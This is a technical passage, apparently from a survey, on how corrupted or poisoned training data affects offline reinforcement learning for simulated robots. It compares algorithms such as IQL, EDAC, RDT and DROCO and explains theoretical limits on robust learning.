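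| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |

Behaviour cloning's loss of 0.4 per cent understates how much corruption can harm it. The method ignores rewards and next states, so the half of the tests that corrupted them could not affect it. In the other half, small gains offset some real losses: state noise cut its walker2d score from 16.0 to 9.6. Its average of 23.7 is also low to begin with, because the method copies the poor early attempts in the medium-replay data along with the better ones. It did better on datasets that mix expert and medium-quality behaviour, averaging 69.3 under random corruption, ahead of CQL at 64.2 but behind IQL at 81.5.

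Adversarial changes to the actions halved behaviour cloning's score, from 23.8 to 11.6. Unlike random noise, these changes push the labels towards low-value actions, so averaging does not remove them.

EDAC shows the opposite pattern. The published figures imply an average score of about 75 on clean data, compared with about 63 for IQL. EDAC kept that level when the actions were noisy, probably because its policy follows the Q function rather than copying the recorded actions. It scored close to zero when the states or next states were false. On walker2d, even a corruption rate of 10 per cent badly affected both EDAC and MSG, except when the actions were corrupted.

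### Why false next states do so much damage

Yang and colleagues trace much of the harm from dynamics corruption to the distribution of the Q targets. They measured it with kurtosis, which shows how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i - \bar X)^2\Big)^2}.$$

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 out of 100 values are 0 and the other two are 10 and −10, the kurtosis is 50. A distribution with many such extremes is called heavy-tailed.

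A sample of 2,048 targets, taken after training IQL for 3 million steps, showed that reward corruption had hardly changed the shape of the distribution, while dynamics corruption had made it heavy-tailed. Heavier tails generally went with lower returns. The difference may be because a random false reward in these tests lies between −30 and 30, while a false next state can replace a posture valued at 250 with one valued at almost nothing.

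IQL normally fits its Q function by squared error, so each record's influence on the network grows with the size of its error. A target that is off by 150 has 150 times the influence of one that is off by 1, and a few corrupted records can outweigh many clean ones. When Yang and colleagues switched to a loss that limits this influence, IQL performed much better under dynamics corruption, so the heavy tails probably cause some of the damage.

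As a safeguard, IQL is usually implemented with two Q networks and uses the lower of their two estimates. This helps under most kinds of corruption, because the networks disagree more about corrupted records and the lower estimate reduces those records' influence on the policy. Under dynamics corruption, however, it adds to the problem, and a version with a single Q network did better. The heavy-tailed targets keep the two networks' estimates apart, and each update uses the lower one, which feeds into the next round of targets. On the hopper task, the average Q value diverged downwards.

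A simplified calculation shows how fast this can happen. If the two networks have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate is on average $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, below the truth. When the shortfall passes through every target, it accumulates to

$$\frac{0.56\,\sigma}{1-\gamma} \approx 56\,\sigma \qquad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99.$$

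An error of only 5 in each network would thus lower the values by about 280, more than the whole value of the hopper's posture in the earlier example. If the networks disagree more as their estimates fall, the values could keep falling.

### Why copying recorded actions limits the damage

IQL has two main parts, and Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method, to find out which one makes it resilient. One part is expectile regression, which fits the baseline $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared loss:

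$$L(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

With the usual $\tau = 0.7$, setting $V$ too low costs more than setting it too high, so $V$ leans towards the better recorded actions. The other part is the weighted imitation that trains the policy. The experiment used the hopper and walker2d under a mixed attack, with each element corrupted in 10 per cent of the transitions, and compared four versions:

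- Standard IQL, with $\tau = 0.7$, did best.
- Setting $\tau$ to 0.5, which makes the loss symmetric, lowered the score.
- Removing expectile regression but keeping weighted imitation also lowered it.
- Keeping expectile regression but training the policy to maximise $Q$ directly brought the score down to nearly zero, far below behaviour cloning.

Expectile regression therefore improves performance, but the resilience comes mainly from supervised policy learning, which uses recorded actions as labels. Suppose corrupted data lead the Q function to value an unrecorded, extreme torque at 400, when the best recorded action is worth 250. A policy that maximises $Q$ moves towards the extreme torque. Weighted imitation copies only recorded actions, so the error can only change their weights. Those weights can still be badly wrong, because they grow exponentially with the estimated advantage.

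SQL also trains its policy by weighted imitation, but it averaged only 3.3 with corrupted states, compared with 33.5 for IQL. Supervised policy learning evidently helps only in combination with other features of the method.

Corruption can also do damage that standard evaluations don't show. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured the kurtosis of IQL's policy on the hopper and found that corruption makes the policy heavy-tailed, with small but unwanted probabilities on poor actions. The effect was strongest under reward corruption, which barely disturbs the Q targets. The heavy tail matters little in a standard evaluation, where the agent always takes its most probable action. But if the agent goes on to learn online, it explores by sampling from the whole distribution. In a small maze, an agent trained on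 corrupted data took longer routes for this reason.

### Why wrong rewards often do little harm

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, and in many cases the agents trained on the altered rewards still performed well. Some hopper agents did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

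Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A pessimistic learner gives a low value to anything that leads outside the dataset, whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0.$$

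Here $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward, and $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the data distribution never produces that state-action pair, and 0 otherwise. Throughout the episode, the policy has to stay where there are data. Li and colleagues call the tendency to do so a survival instinct.

Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data are suitably biased. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so the long trajectories in most hopper datasets are also the successful ones. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore learns to stay upright. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues ended episodes when the agent touched lava but let it stay at the goal indefinitely. A pessimistic learner found the goal under all three false rewards, while behaviour cloning failed even though it does not use rewards.

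For the false-reward tests on the hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that mark the end of an episode after a fall, which probably strengthened the effect. A pessimistic learner then avoids falling, because a fall leads to states the data doesn't cover. If those transitions had been kept, negated rewards could have made an early fall attractive, because it would stop the penalties.

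The protection weakens when the data contain many different ways to survive. On the medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d, agents trained with false rewards generally did worse than agents trained with true ones. Every halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length does not indicate quality, and in most cases agents trained with false rewards did at best about as well as behaviour cloning. The algorithm also matters, as CQL failed almost completely with false rewards on walker2d.

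Yang and colleagues used these medium-replay datasets, so the survival instinct probably explains only part of the resilience to reward errors in their tests. Averaging is a simpler explanation, because a Q function fitted by squared error depends on the average reward for similar states and actions. If random draws centred on zero replace 30 per cent of the rewards, the average falls from $r$ to $0.7r$. If 30 per cent of the rewards change sign, it becomes $0.7r - 0.3r = 0.4r$. In both cases the average is still proportional to the true reward, so the best policy stays the same.

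At a corruption scale of 2, the random attack still leaves an average of $0.7r$, though with more noise. The adversarial attack multiplies the altered rewards by −2, which leaves only $0.7r - 0.6r = 0.1r$. IQL's scores in the experiments of Yang and colleagues fit this calculation well:

| Robot | Random, scale 1 | Random, scale 2 | Adversarial, scale 1 | Adversarial, scale 2 | Behaviour cloning |
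|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 65.3 | 56.0 | 73.5 | 22.9 | 16.0 |
| Hopper | 69.7 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 24.7 | 19.5 |

When the average reward shrinks to a tenth, the advantages shrink with it. IQL then gives nearly equal weight to all recorded actions, which would explain why its scores approach those of behaviour cloning.

### Small changes to influential records

Averaging protects a learner only if the errors fall on records at random, but an attacker can choose the records that matter most. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) compared the two cases on walker2d by limiting the total change to the dataset. In the most damaging setting for CQL, random noise reduced CQL's return from 3,718 to 3,152, and a targeted attack reduced it from 3,718 to 681, a loss of 82 per cent.

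IQL was again more resilient than CQL. The targeted attack reduced its return by 14 to 33 per cent across seven settings, and random noise had almost no effect. IQL started from a return of 1,779, lower than CQL's, but still earned 1,197 in the setting that reduced CQL to 681. CQL's small loss under random noise did not predict its large loss under the targeted attack.

*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses from fewer changes. The attack altered 1 per cent of the data, with a perturbation size of 5 per cent, and targeted rare sequences of behaviour. Returns fell by 83 per cent on average over four learning methods and four tasks, and by 90 per cent when the attacker also used features from a trained agent. Even without those features, behaviour cloning's return on the hopper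 task also dropped, from 3,450 to 384.

That last result is surprising, because 99 per cent of the labels were intact. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adversarial changes to 30 per cent of the actions only halved behaviour cloning's score. Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to lost coverage: if the few examples of an uncommon but necessary manoeuvre disappear, the agent can't learn it from the rest of the data. Recovering from a stumble could be one such manoeuvre. An effect this large needs independent confirmation, but at the least, we can't infer that a method will withstand poisoning because it withstands random noise.

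### Random actions during data collection

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder disturbance that is also called corruption. The researchers replaced 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions with random ones while collecting the data. The robot carried out these random actions, and the dataset records the rewards and next states that followed, so every transition is accurate even though the behaviour is worse.

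DriftQL trains a policy network that proposes several actions for each state. One part of the loss pulls the proposals towards the recorded action and pushes them apart, and another part moves them towards higher Q values. On a task in which a robot arm handles a cube, DriftQL had the highest success rate at all three levels of randomness. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, a simpler method called ReBRAC did better at the milder levels, and DriftQL led only at 40 per cent randomness.

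DriftQL follows the Q function directly, as did the version of IQL that collapsed in the ablation. DriftQL may have held up because its data was different. Random actions are poor examples to copy, but their recorded outcomes are correct, so the Q function can still learn from them which actions to avoid.

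## Why a test-time defence does not undo damage done in training

The total shortfall of an agent trained on corrupted data has two parts. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy learned from the corrupted data, $J$ the return in the undisturbed environment and $J_\nu$ the return under a test-time perturbation $\nu$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J_\nu(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{lost in training}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\hat\pi) - J_\nu(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{lost in use}}.$$

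Test-time defences aim to reduce how much performance a policy loses when it receives false observations in use. A policy can lose none and still be useless. For example, a hopper that applies the same torques whatever it observes is unaffected by false observations, but it soon falls over.

Smoothing and distributionally robust learning act during training, so they can also affect the loss in training, as RORL's better scores on clean data suggest. But neither method can distinguish false records from true ones. Each keeps the policy stable around a reference point taken from the data, and corruption moves that point.

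### How corruption moves the reference point

The smoothing penalty compares $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$ with $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, the policy's own action at a recorded state $s$. Both come from the network being trained, and no term in the penalty compares either with the correct action. If false labels have taught the hopper to lean too far forward at $s$, the penalty is lowest when it also leans too far forward at every nearby observation.

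Distributionally robust learning builds its uncertainty set around a nominal model $P^o$, which the learner estimates from recorded next states. False next states shift this estimate, but only by a limited amount. If 30 per cent of the next states recorded for each state and action are false, the recorded distribution lies at most 0.3 from the true one in total variation. An uncertainty set of radius 0.3 therefore contains the true environment, and the worst-case value is still a valid lower bound on the true value, provided the rewards are correct and the data plentiful.

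For a long task, that bound is nearly useless. Suppose a hopper receives a reward of 3 per step and never falls in the true environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. In the worst environment of the set, it falls with probability 0.3 at every step, so its value $V$ satisfies $V = 3 + 0.99 \times 0.7\,V$, which gives about 10. A radius large enough to cover the standard corruption rate therefore makes the learner plan for an environment where almost no hopper stays upright for ten steps.

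An input cleaner such as DMBP learns to restore the states recorded in its training data, so it also learns to reproduce any errors they contain. An experiment in *ADG* supports this account. It used a diffusion model to find false records in a Kitchen dataset and an Adroit dataset with randomly corrupted states. With the standard training loss, the model detected some of the false records at first, but it soon overfitted to them and stopped detecting them. The experiment did not test DMBP itself, so it doesn't show how much a cleaner trained on false states would harm a deployed policy.

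Smoothing can in principle repair one kind of training damage. Suppose the dataset pairs the correct action with a slightly wrong state $\tilde s$ instead of the true state $s$. If the two states differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, $s$ lies inside the ball around $\tilde s$, and the penalty trains the policy to act at $s$ as it does at $\tilde s$, where the recorded action is the right one for $s$. A small calibration error during recording could fall within this range, but the noise in the standard protocol is far too large. It reaches one standard deviation, while RORL's largest training radius was 0.07. If that radius is also in standard deviations, only 7 per cent of the draws for a single coordinate fall inside it, and almost none fall inside it for all 11 of the hopper's coordinates at once.

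Backdoors are another exception, because the planted behaviour occurs only when the deployed agent's input contains a trigger, which a test-time defence may be able to block.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which always gives a reward of 1.0, and action B, which always gives 0.6. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. A logging fault records 30 per cent of A's rewards as −1, so A's average in the dataset is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. A learner that compares averages picks B and receives 0.4 less than A would give every time it acts.

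If the agent's choice depends on a sensor reading, smoothing makes it wrongly choose B for all similar readings too. An input cleaner has nothing to correct, because the deployed sensor works and its readings look like those in the dataset.

A worst-case rule also picks B. With a radius of 0.3 in total variation, the adversary can move 30 per cent of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst possible one, −1. This gives B a value of 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12. For A, the adversary takes the 30 per cent from the correct records, which leaves 40 per cent at 1 and 60 per cent at −1, for a value of −0.2. The set includes the true distribution of A's rewards, but the rule shifts the estimate further from it by doubling the weight of the false outcome from 30 to 60 per cent.

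The false records do not affect the median, because they make up less than half of A's data. The median is 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Mean of the recorded rewards | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Worst case within 0.3 of the recorded rewards | −0.2 | 0.12 | B |
| Median of the recorded rewards | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Median first, then worst case within 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | A |

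In the last row, the learner treats each median as a known reward and then applies the worst-case rule to it. The two methods are therefore compatible, provided the learner deals with the false records before it plans for a bad environment.

Suppose instead that A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B always gives 0.5, and the fault records 30 per cent of B's rewards as 1. B's average rises to 0.65, so the ordinary learner wrongly picks B. The worst-case rule removes exactly the inflated records. It values B at 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05 and A at 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12, so it correctly picks A. Worst-case planning can thus protect against errors that inflate a bad action's rewards, but it adds to the harm when errors make a good action look bad.

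Using the median assumes that the low rewards are errors. If A really gives a reward of −1 in 30 per cent of cases, perhaps because the robot sometimes falls, its true average is 0.4 and B is the better choice. The median would then hide a real risk. The recorded rewards are the same either way, so the learner can't tell from them alone whether a low value is an error or a real outcome.

### Worst-case planning and outliers

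The formulas for long tasks show the same difference. The robust target of Panaganti and colleagues contains $\min(V(s'), \eta)$, which caps high next-state values and leaves low ones unchanged, so a low value from a false next state enters the target in full. Robust statistics instead limits the influence of any record that lies far from the rest, whether it is too high or too low. A common tool is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 30, an error of 150 has no more influence on the network than an error of 30.

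A learner that needs both kinds of protection can combine the two methods, as Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did with the DROCO algorithm in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*. They added a Huber loss because their worst-case targets could make value estimates too high or too low. Low estimates appeared to be more common in their experiments, which they attribute to the step that takes the minimum. This fits the two-action example, although their data came from a second version of the robot and contained no deliberately falsified records.

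### Training on corrupted data and testing under perturbation

Xu and colleagues tested both disturbances together. They corrupted the states, actions and rewards at random, each at the standard rate of 30 per cent and scale of 1. If the errors fall independently, about 66 per cent of the time steps contain at least one. They used test-time radii of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

The comparison included RORL and three methods that are not test-time defences. RIQL is a version of IQL that Yang, Zhong and colleagues built to resist corrupted data. The Decision Transformer has no Q function and predicts each action from the recent trajectory and the return still to be earned. Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds protections against corrupted data.

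RORL failed, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted data. RIQL and the Decision Transformer lost much of their performance as the perturbation grew, while RDT remained stable even at a radius of 0.5. The harder of the two perturbations targeted a separate IQL policy, so an attack targeting RDT itself could have done more damage.

At radius 0, the agents receive true observations, so any shortfall comes from training. *ADG* reports scores for this case under closely related corruption, with random noise in the states, actions and rewards. The table averages these scores over the three tasks in each group. The agents trained on the full Kitchen datasets and 1 per cent of the Adroit trajectories.

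| Method | Kitchen | Adroit |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2 | 0 |
| IQL | 9 | 40 |
| RIQL | 12 | 55 |
| Decision Transformer | 36 | 32 |
| RDT | 49 | 87 |

RDT is well ahead before any test-time perturbation, so its lead in the combined test comes partly from learning better from corrupted data. Only the change in score between radius 0 and radius 0.5 measures resistance to false observations. If a method scores near zero at radius 0, its score has little room to fall, so a flat curve would not show that it resists perturbation.

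RORL failed, as the reference-point argument predicts, but its failure is weak evidence for the argument. RORL was the only test-time defence in the comparison, which included no input cleaner or distributionally robust learner. The failure may also have had little to do with RORL's smoothing, because RORL relies on an ensemble of Q functions, and such ensembles often fail on corrupted data with or without smoothing.

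Results for UWMSG, another ensemble method that Xu and colleagues tested, make this explanation plausible. UWMSG is designed for corrupted rewards and next states, and gives less weight to records on which its Q functions disagree. Without any test-time perturbation, it scored 0 on all three Kitchen tasks and between −0.3 and 0.4 on the Adroit tasks, whether the random corruption affected states, actions or rewards. Giving its policy the same transformer architecture as RDT did not help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is in learning the Q values.

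Small datasets and unfamiliar tasks may also have contributed to RORL's failure. CQL, which is pessimistic but not an ensemble method, still scored about 0 on Adroit after *ADG* had repaired the corrupted data, so CQL's failure there may have had little to do with corruption. RORL's own experiments covered halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, whereas Xu and colleagues claim gains under perturbation only for Kitchen and Adroit and leave the MuJoCo robots to future work. We can't tell how much of RORL's failure the corruption caused without its scores on clean versions of the same small datasets.

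A better test would be to train the same ensemble with and without smoothing, on clean and on corrupted data, and then evaluate all four agents with and without perturbed observations. If the reference-point argument is right, smoothing should reduce the performance lost to perturbed observations on both datasets but recover little of the performance lost to corrupted training data. Adding a smoothing penalty to RDT would be just as informative, since RDT can already learn from the corrupted data.

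RDT's own stability also needs an explanation, because it was built for corrupted data, not false observations. It may have learned to tolerate noisy inputs from the noisy states in its training data, but the Decision Transformer trained on the same data and did not hold up as well. RDT also remained robust on Kitchen and Adroit when only the actions or only the rewards were false. One of its protections randomly drops parts of the network's internal representation of each input during training. This discourages the network from relying on any single feature, which could help with both corrupted data and false observations.

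*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also makes the general claim, in its introduction, that test-time defences can't cope with corrupted data. It cites RORL and the work of Panaganti and colleagues among its examples but tests neither. It compares its method, TRACER, with behaviour cloning, five ordinary offline learners or ensembles designed for clean or corrupted data, and RIQL.

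The results for EDAC and MSG add to the evidence about ensembles. With states, actions, rewards and next states all corrupted, EDAC averaged 0.7 on the three MuJoCo robots and MSG averaged 7.5, compared with 16.0 for behaviour cloning and 24.5 for TRACER. Neither EDAC nor MSG has special protection against false observations, so smoothing can't be the reason they did badly.

### Policies that cope with shifted data but fail in use

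Protection against bad training data does not guarantee protection at test time either. Qiao and colleagues study agents that learn from two datasets. The target dataset is small but comes from the robot that the agent will control. The source dataset is larger but comes from a robot or simulator with different dynamics. Its next states are therefore wrong for the target robot, much as in dynamics corruption. But they are accurate for the robot or simulator that produced them, and the learner knows which dataset each transition came from.

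In their first experiment, the target was the standard hopper and the source was a hopper with restricted joint rotation. They trained a policy with IGDF, which selects the source transitions most relevant to the target, then changed the target hopper's joints during testing. The table shows how much of its undisturbed score the policy lost.

| Target dataset | Easy change | Medium change | Hard change |
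|---|---|---|---|
| Full expert dataset | 17.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| 10 per cent of it | 56.2% | 77.3% | 86.5% |

IGDF's protection against mismatched training data did not prevent these losses. Qiao and colleagues attribute them to a gap between the robot's true dynamics and the dynamics in the target data. A smaller dataset reflects the true dynamics less accurately, and the policy overfits to those inaccurate dynamics. The experiment had no agent trained on target data alone, so mixing in source data may have made the policy fragile or may only have failed to make it more robust. Expert data could also have contributed, since the offline agents that Ayabe and colleagues trained on such data performed poorly with faulty motors.

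DROCO addresses both problems by treating the two datasets differently. It first trains an ensemble of models on the target data to predict the next state. For a target transition, it uses the ordinary value target. For a source transition, each model predicts where the target robot would have ended up, and DROCO finds the lowest value among these predictions $s'_1, \dots, s'_N$. When the underlying learner is IQL, the target is

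$$y = r + \gamma\big[V(s') - \beta\,u\big], \qquad u = V(s') - \min_i V(s'_i).$$

Suppose the recorded next posture of the source hopper has a value of 250, and the predicted next postures for the target hopper have values of 240, 220 and 210. Then $u = 250 - 210 = 40$. With a reward of 3 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the training target falls from 250.5 to 210.9 at $\beta = 1$, or to 230.7 at $\beta = 0.5$.

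At $\beta = 1$, the recorded value cancels out and the target depends only on the predictions. If the source transition led to a posture worth only 100, the target would still be 210.9. DROCO can correct a value that is too low as well as one that is too high, which a worst-case rule centred on the source data could not do. It replaces a reference point from unreliable data with one from trusted data. A learner with a single corrupted dataset has no labelled set of trusted transitions, so it would have to find or obtain one before using this method.

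Qiao and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version that takes the lowest value within a distance $\epsilon$ of the source robot's next state. If that region covers every next state the target robot could reach, the estimate $\hat Q$ for each source transition satisfies

$$Q^* - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon K}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat Q \;\le\; Q^*.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value under the best policy that uses only actions supported by the data, and $K$ limits how quickly the Q function can change between nearby states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate is never too high and is at most $198\,\epsilon K$ too low. A companion result shows that, at test time, the policy's actual value is at least the learned estimate as long as changes to the target dynamics stay below a certain size.

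A larger $\epsilon$ allows for larger changes at test time, but it also makes the learner more cautious and can lower its performance on the unchanged robot. Qiao and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. The practical algorithm uses a finite set of predictions instead of the full region, so the guarantee applies to it only approximately. Its models learn from scarce target data and can be wrong.

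On the unchanged target robots, DROCO averaged a normalised score of 69 over 16 datasets in which the source robot's joints moved differently. The next best method, OTDF, averaged 61. On the halfcheetah expert data, DROCO scored lower than OTDF without disturbance but kept more of its score under perturbation. In the table, the first perturbation changes the robot's body shape slightly, and the second moves each next state to the nearby state with the lowest Q value. The scores under perturbation were calculated from the reported percentage losses.

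| Method | No perturbation | Slightly changed body | Adversarial next states, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

DROCO lost 42 per cent from the slight change of body and 19 per cent from an easy change to the joints. Qiao and colleagues suggest that this is because the source data contained altered joints but no altered bodies. If so, some of DROCO's resistance comes from training on a similar change and may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

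The best balance between the two protections also varied by task. On medium-quality data, hopper did best with $\beta = 0.1$, which nearly turns off the worst-case penalty, while walker2d did best with $\beta = 1$. A Huber threshold of 5 limited large errors too strictly and reduced performance on medium-replay data. Most tasks did best with 30 or 50. All these results come from MuJoCo robots. On Adroit and on a maze task with a four-legged robot, neither DROCO nor the methods it was compared with achieved meaningful performance.

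## How much any learner can recover from corrupted data

In the earlier choice between two actions, the median picked the right one because only 30 per cent of action A's records were false. An adversary with the same overall corruption rate can do more damage by concentrating on one action. Suppose 400 of a dataset's 1,000 records show action A, and the adversary alters 300 of those. Then 75 per cent of A's records are false. If the false rewards are −1 and the true ones are 1, A's mean is −0.5 and its median is −1. Choosing by either the mean or the median now leads to B, which gives only 0.6.

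If an action makes up a share $\nu$ of the data and the adversary alters a share $\epsilon$ of all records, up to $\epsilon/\nu$ of that action's records can be false. The median fails once this fraction exceeds one half.

| Action's share of the data | False share at a corruption rate of 1% | At 5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
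| 2% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At a corruption rate of 30 per cent, the median is reliable only for an action with more than 60 per cent of the records, and at most one action can have that many. The standard experimental protocol spreads errors evenly, so about 30 per cent of each action's records are false. This probably largely explains why some learners still do well at this rate.

### The linear model

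Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a general limit. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed the smoothing penalty.) They work with linear Markov decision processes, in which a known function $\phi(s,a)$ describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features:

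$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta + \text{noise}, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s').$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\theta$ or $\mu$. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, and rewards are not discounted. The average reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and each feature vector has length at most 1. The simplest case is a table with one feature for each state-action pair, so $d$ is the number of pairs.

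Linearity makes the learning problem manageable because the expected target $r + V(s')$ is a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$, whatever values $V(s')$ the learner assigns to next states. The learner can therefore find the Q function through a series of linear regressions.

The adversary sees the clean dataset of $N$ transitions and replaces up to $\epsilon N$ of them with arbitrary ones. Here $\epsilon$ is the corruption rate, not the radius of a test-time perturbation.

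### The lower bound

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $dH\epsilon$, however the data were collected. They prove this by constructing two problems that produce the same corrupted dataset but have different best policies.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records covering 10 state-action pairs, and an adversary may alter 2 per cent of the records, or 200. The rarest pair, Y, has at most 1,000 records. The data could come from either of two problems. In the first, another pair, X, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and all other pairs give nothing. The second is the same except that Y gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. At most about 200 of Y's records then show a reward, and the adversary sets them all to 0, so the dataset looks just like a clean one from the first problem.

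A learner that chooses X loses 0.1 per step in the second problem, and one that chooses Y loses 0.1 per step in the first. Choosing each half the time loses 0.05 per step in both. In general, the loss per step is of order $d\epsilon$, which is 0.2 here, and the proof arranges the states so that the agent can repeat its choice for at least about half the episode. The adversary's budget is sometimes too small because of chance variation, but the construction works with probability at least 1/4. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary may alter grows in proportion.

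The adversary in this construction changes only rewards. It needs to know how often each state-action pair tends to appear, but it can choose its strategy before seeing the actual records. Once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$, it can control every record of the rarest pair, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is then impossible in the worst case. At a corruption rate of 30 per cent, four pairs are enough for this to happen.

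### Why supervised learning does not have the same limit

In the classic problems of robust statistics, the error caused by corrupted data does not grow with the dimension. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) surveys methods for estimating the mean of $n$ normally distributed samples after an adversary has replaced a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. For a single variable with known variance, the median's error is of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \epsilon$. For $d$ independent variables, an efficient method from 2016 limits the error due to contamination to about $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, whatever the value of $d$. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (2018) gives a similar result for regression with independent, standardised inputs, with an error of order $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$ times the standard deviation of the noise.

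Zhang and colleagues explain the difference as a multi-task effect. Learning a table of rewards means solving $d$ separate estimation problems from one dataset, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. How the error is counted also matters. A supervised learner is usually tested on inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training data, so an error of 0.2 on a pair that makes up a tenth of the data adds only 0.02 to its average error, which equals the corruption rate in the example, with no factor of $d$. An agent's policy, however, can lead it to the same pair repeatedly.

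Uneven data can also make supervised learning harder. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) study normally distributed inputs whose variance differs by direction. The error of their fast algorithm grows with the square root of $\epsilon$ times the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. They also give evidence that an efficient algorithm needs on the order of $d^2$ samples to do substantially better.

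### Robust least-squares value iteration

To see how closely a learner can approach the lower bound, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary regression in a standard algorithm with a robust one. Their method, R-LSVI, works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Split the dataset at random into $H$ parts, one for each time step, and set the value after the last step to 0.
2. For each transition in part $h$, compute the target $y = r + V_{h+1}(s')$.
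3. Fit the weights $w_h$ that predict $y$ from $\phi(s,a)$, using robust regression.
4. Set $Q_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w_h - \Gamma_h(s,a)$ and clip the result to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$. The term $\Gamma_h$, known as a pessimistic bonus, is a penalty for poor coverage.
5. Let the policy take the action with the highest $Q_h$, use that highest value as $V_h(s)$, and move back one step.

The split keeps $V_{h+1}$ independent of the records used at step $h$, which simplifies the proof, but practical versions can leave it out. The analysis treats robust regression as a component with a known error bound, so a better regression method would directly improve the result.

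Zhang and colleagues analyse the algorithm under two levels of coverage. Full coverage requires the data to vary enough in every direction of the feature space that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ is at least $\xi > 0$. In a table, $\xi$ is the share of the rarest state-action pair. Partial coverage requires only that the data represent some policy $\pi$ worth matching. The relative condition number $\kappa_\pi$ measures this coverage. In a table, it is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If $\pi$ spends half its time on a pair that makes up 5 per cent of the records, $\kappa_\pi$ is at least 10.

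| | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy used for comparison | The best policy | Any policy with finite $\kappa_\pi$ |
| Penalty $\Gamma_h$ | None | Grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and with poor coverage |
| Bound on the loss with unlimited data | Order $H^3\epsilon/\xi$ | Order $H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa_\pi\,\epsilon}$ |
| Needs to know $\epsilon$ | No, if the regression method does not | Yes |

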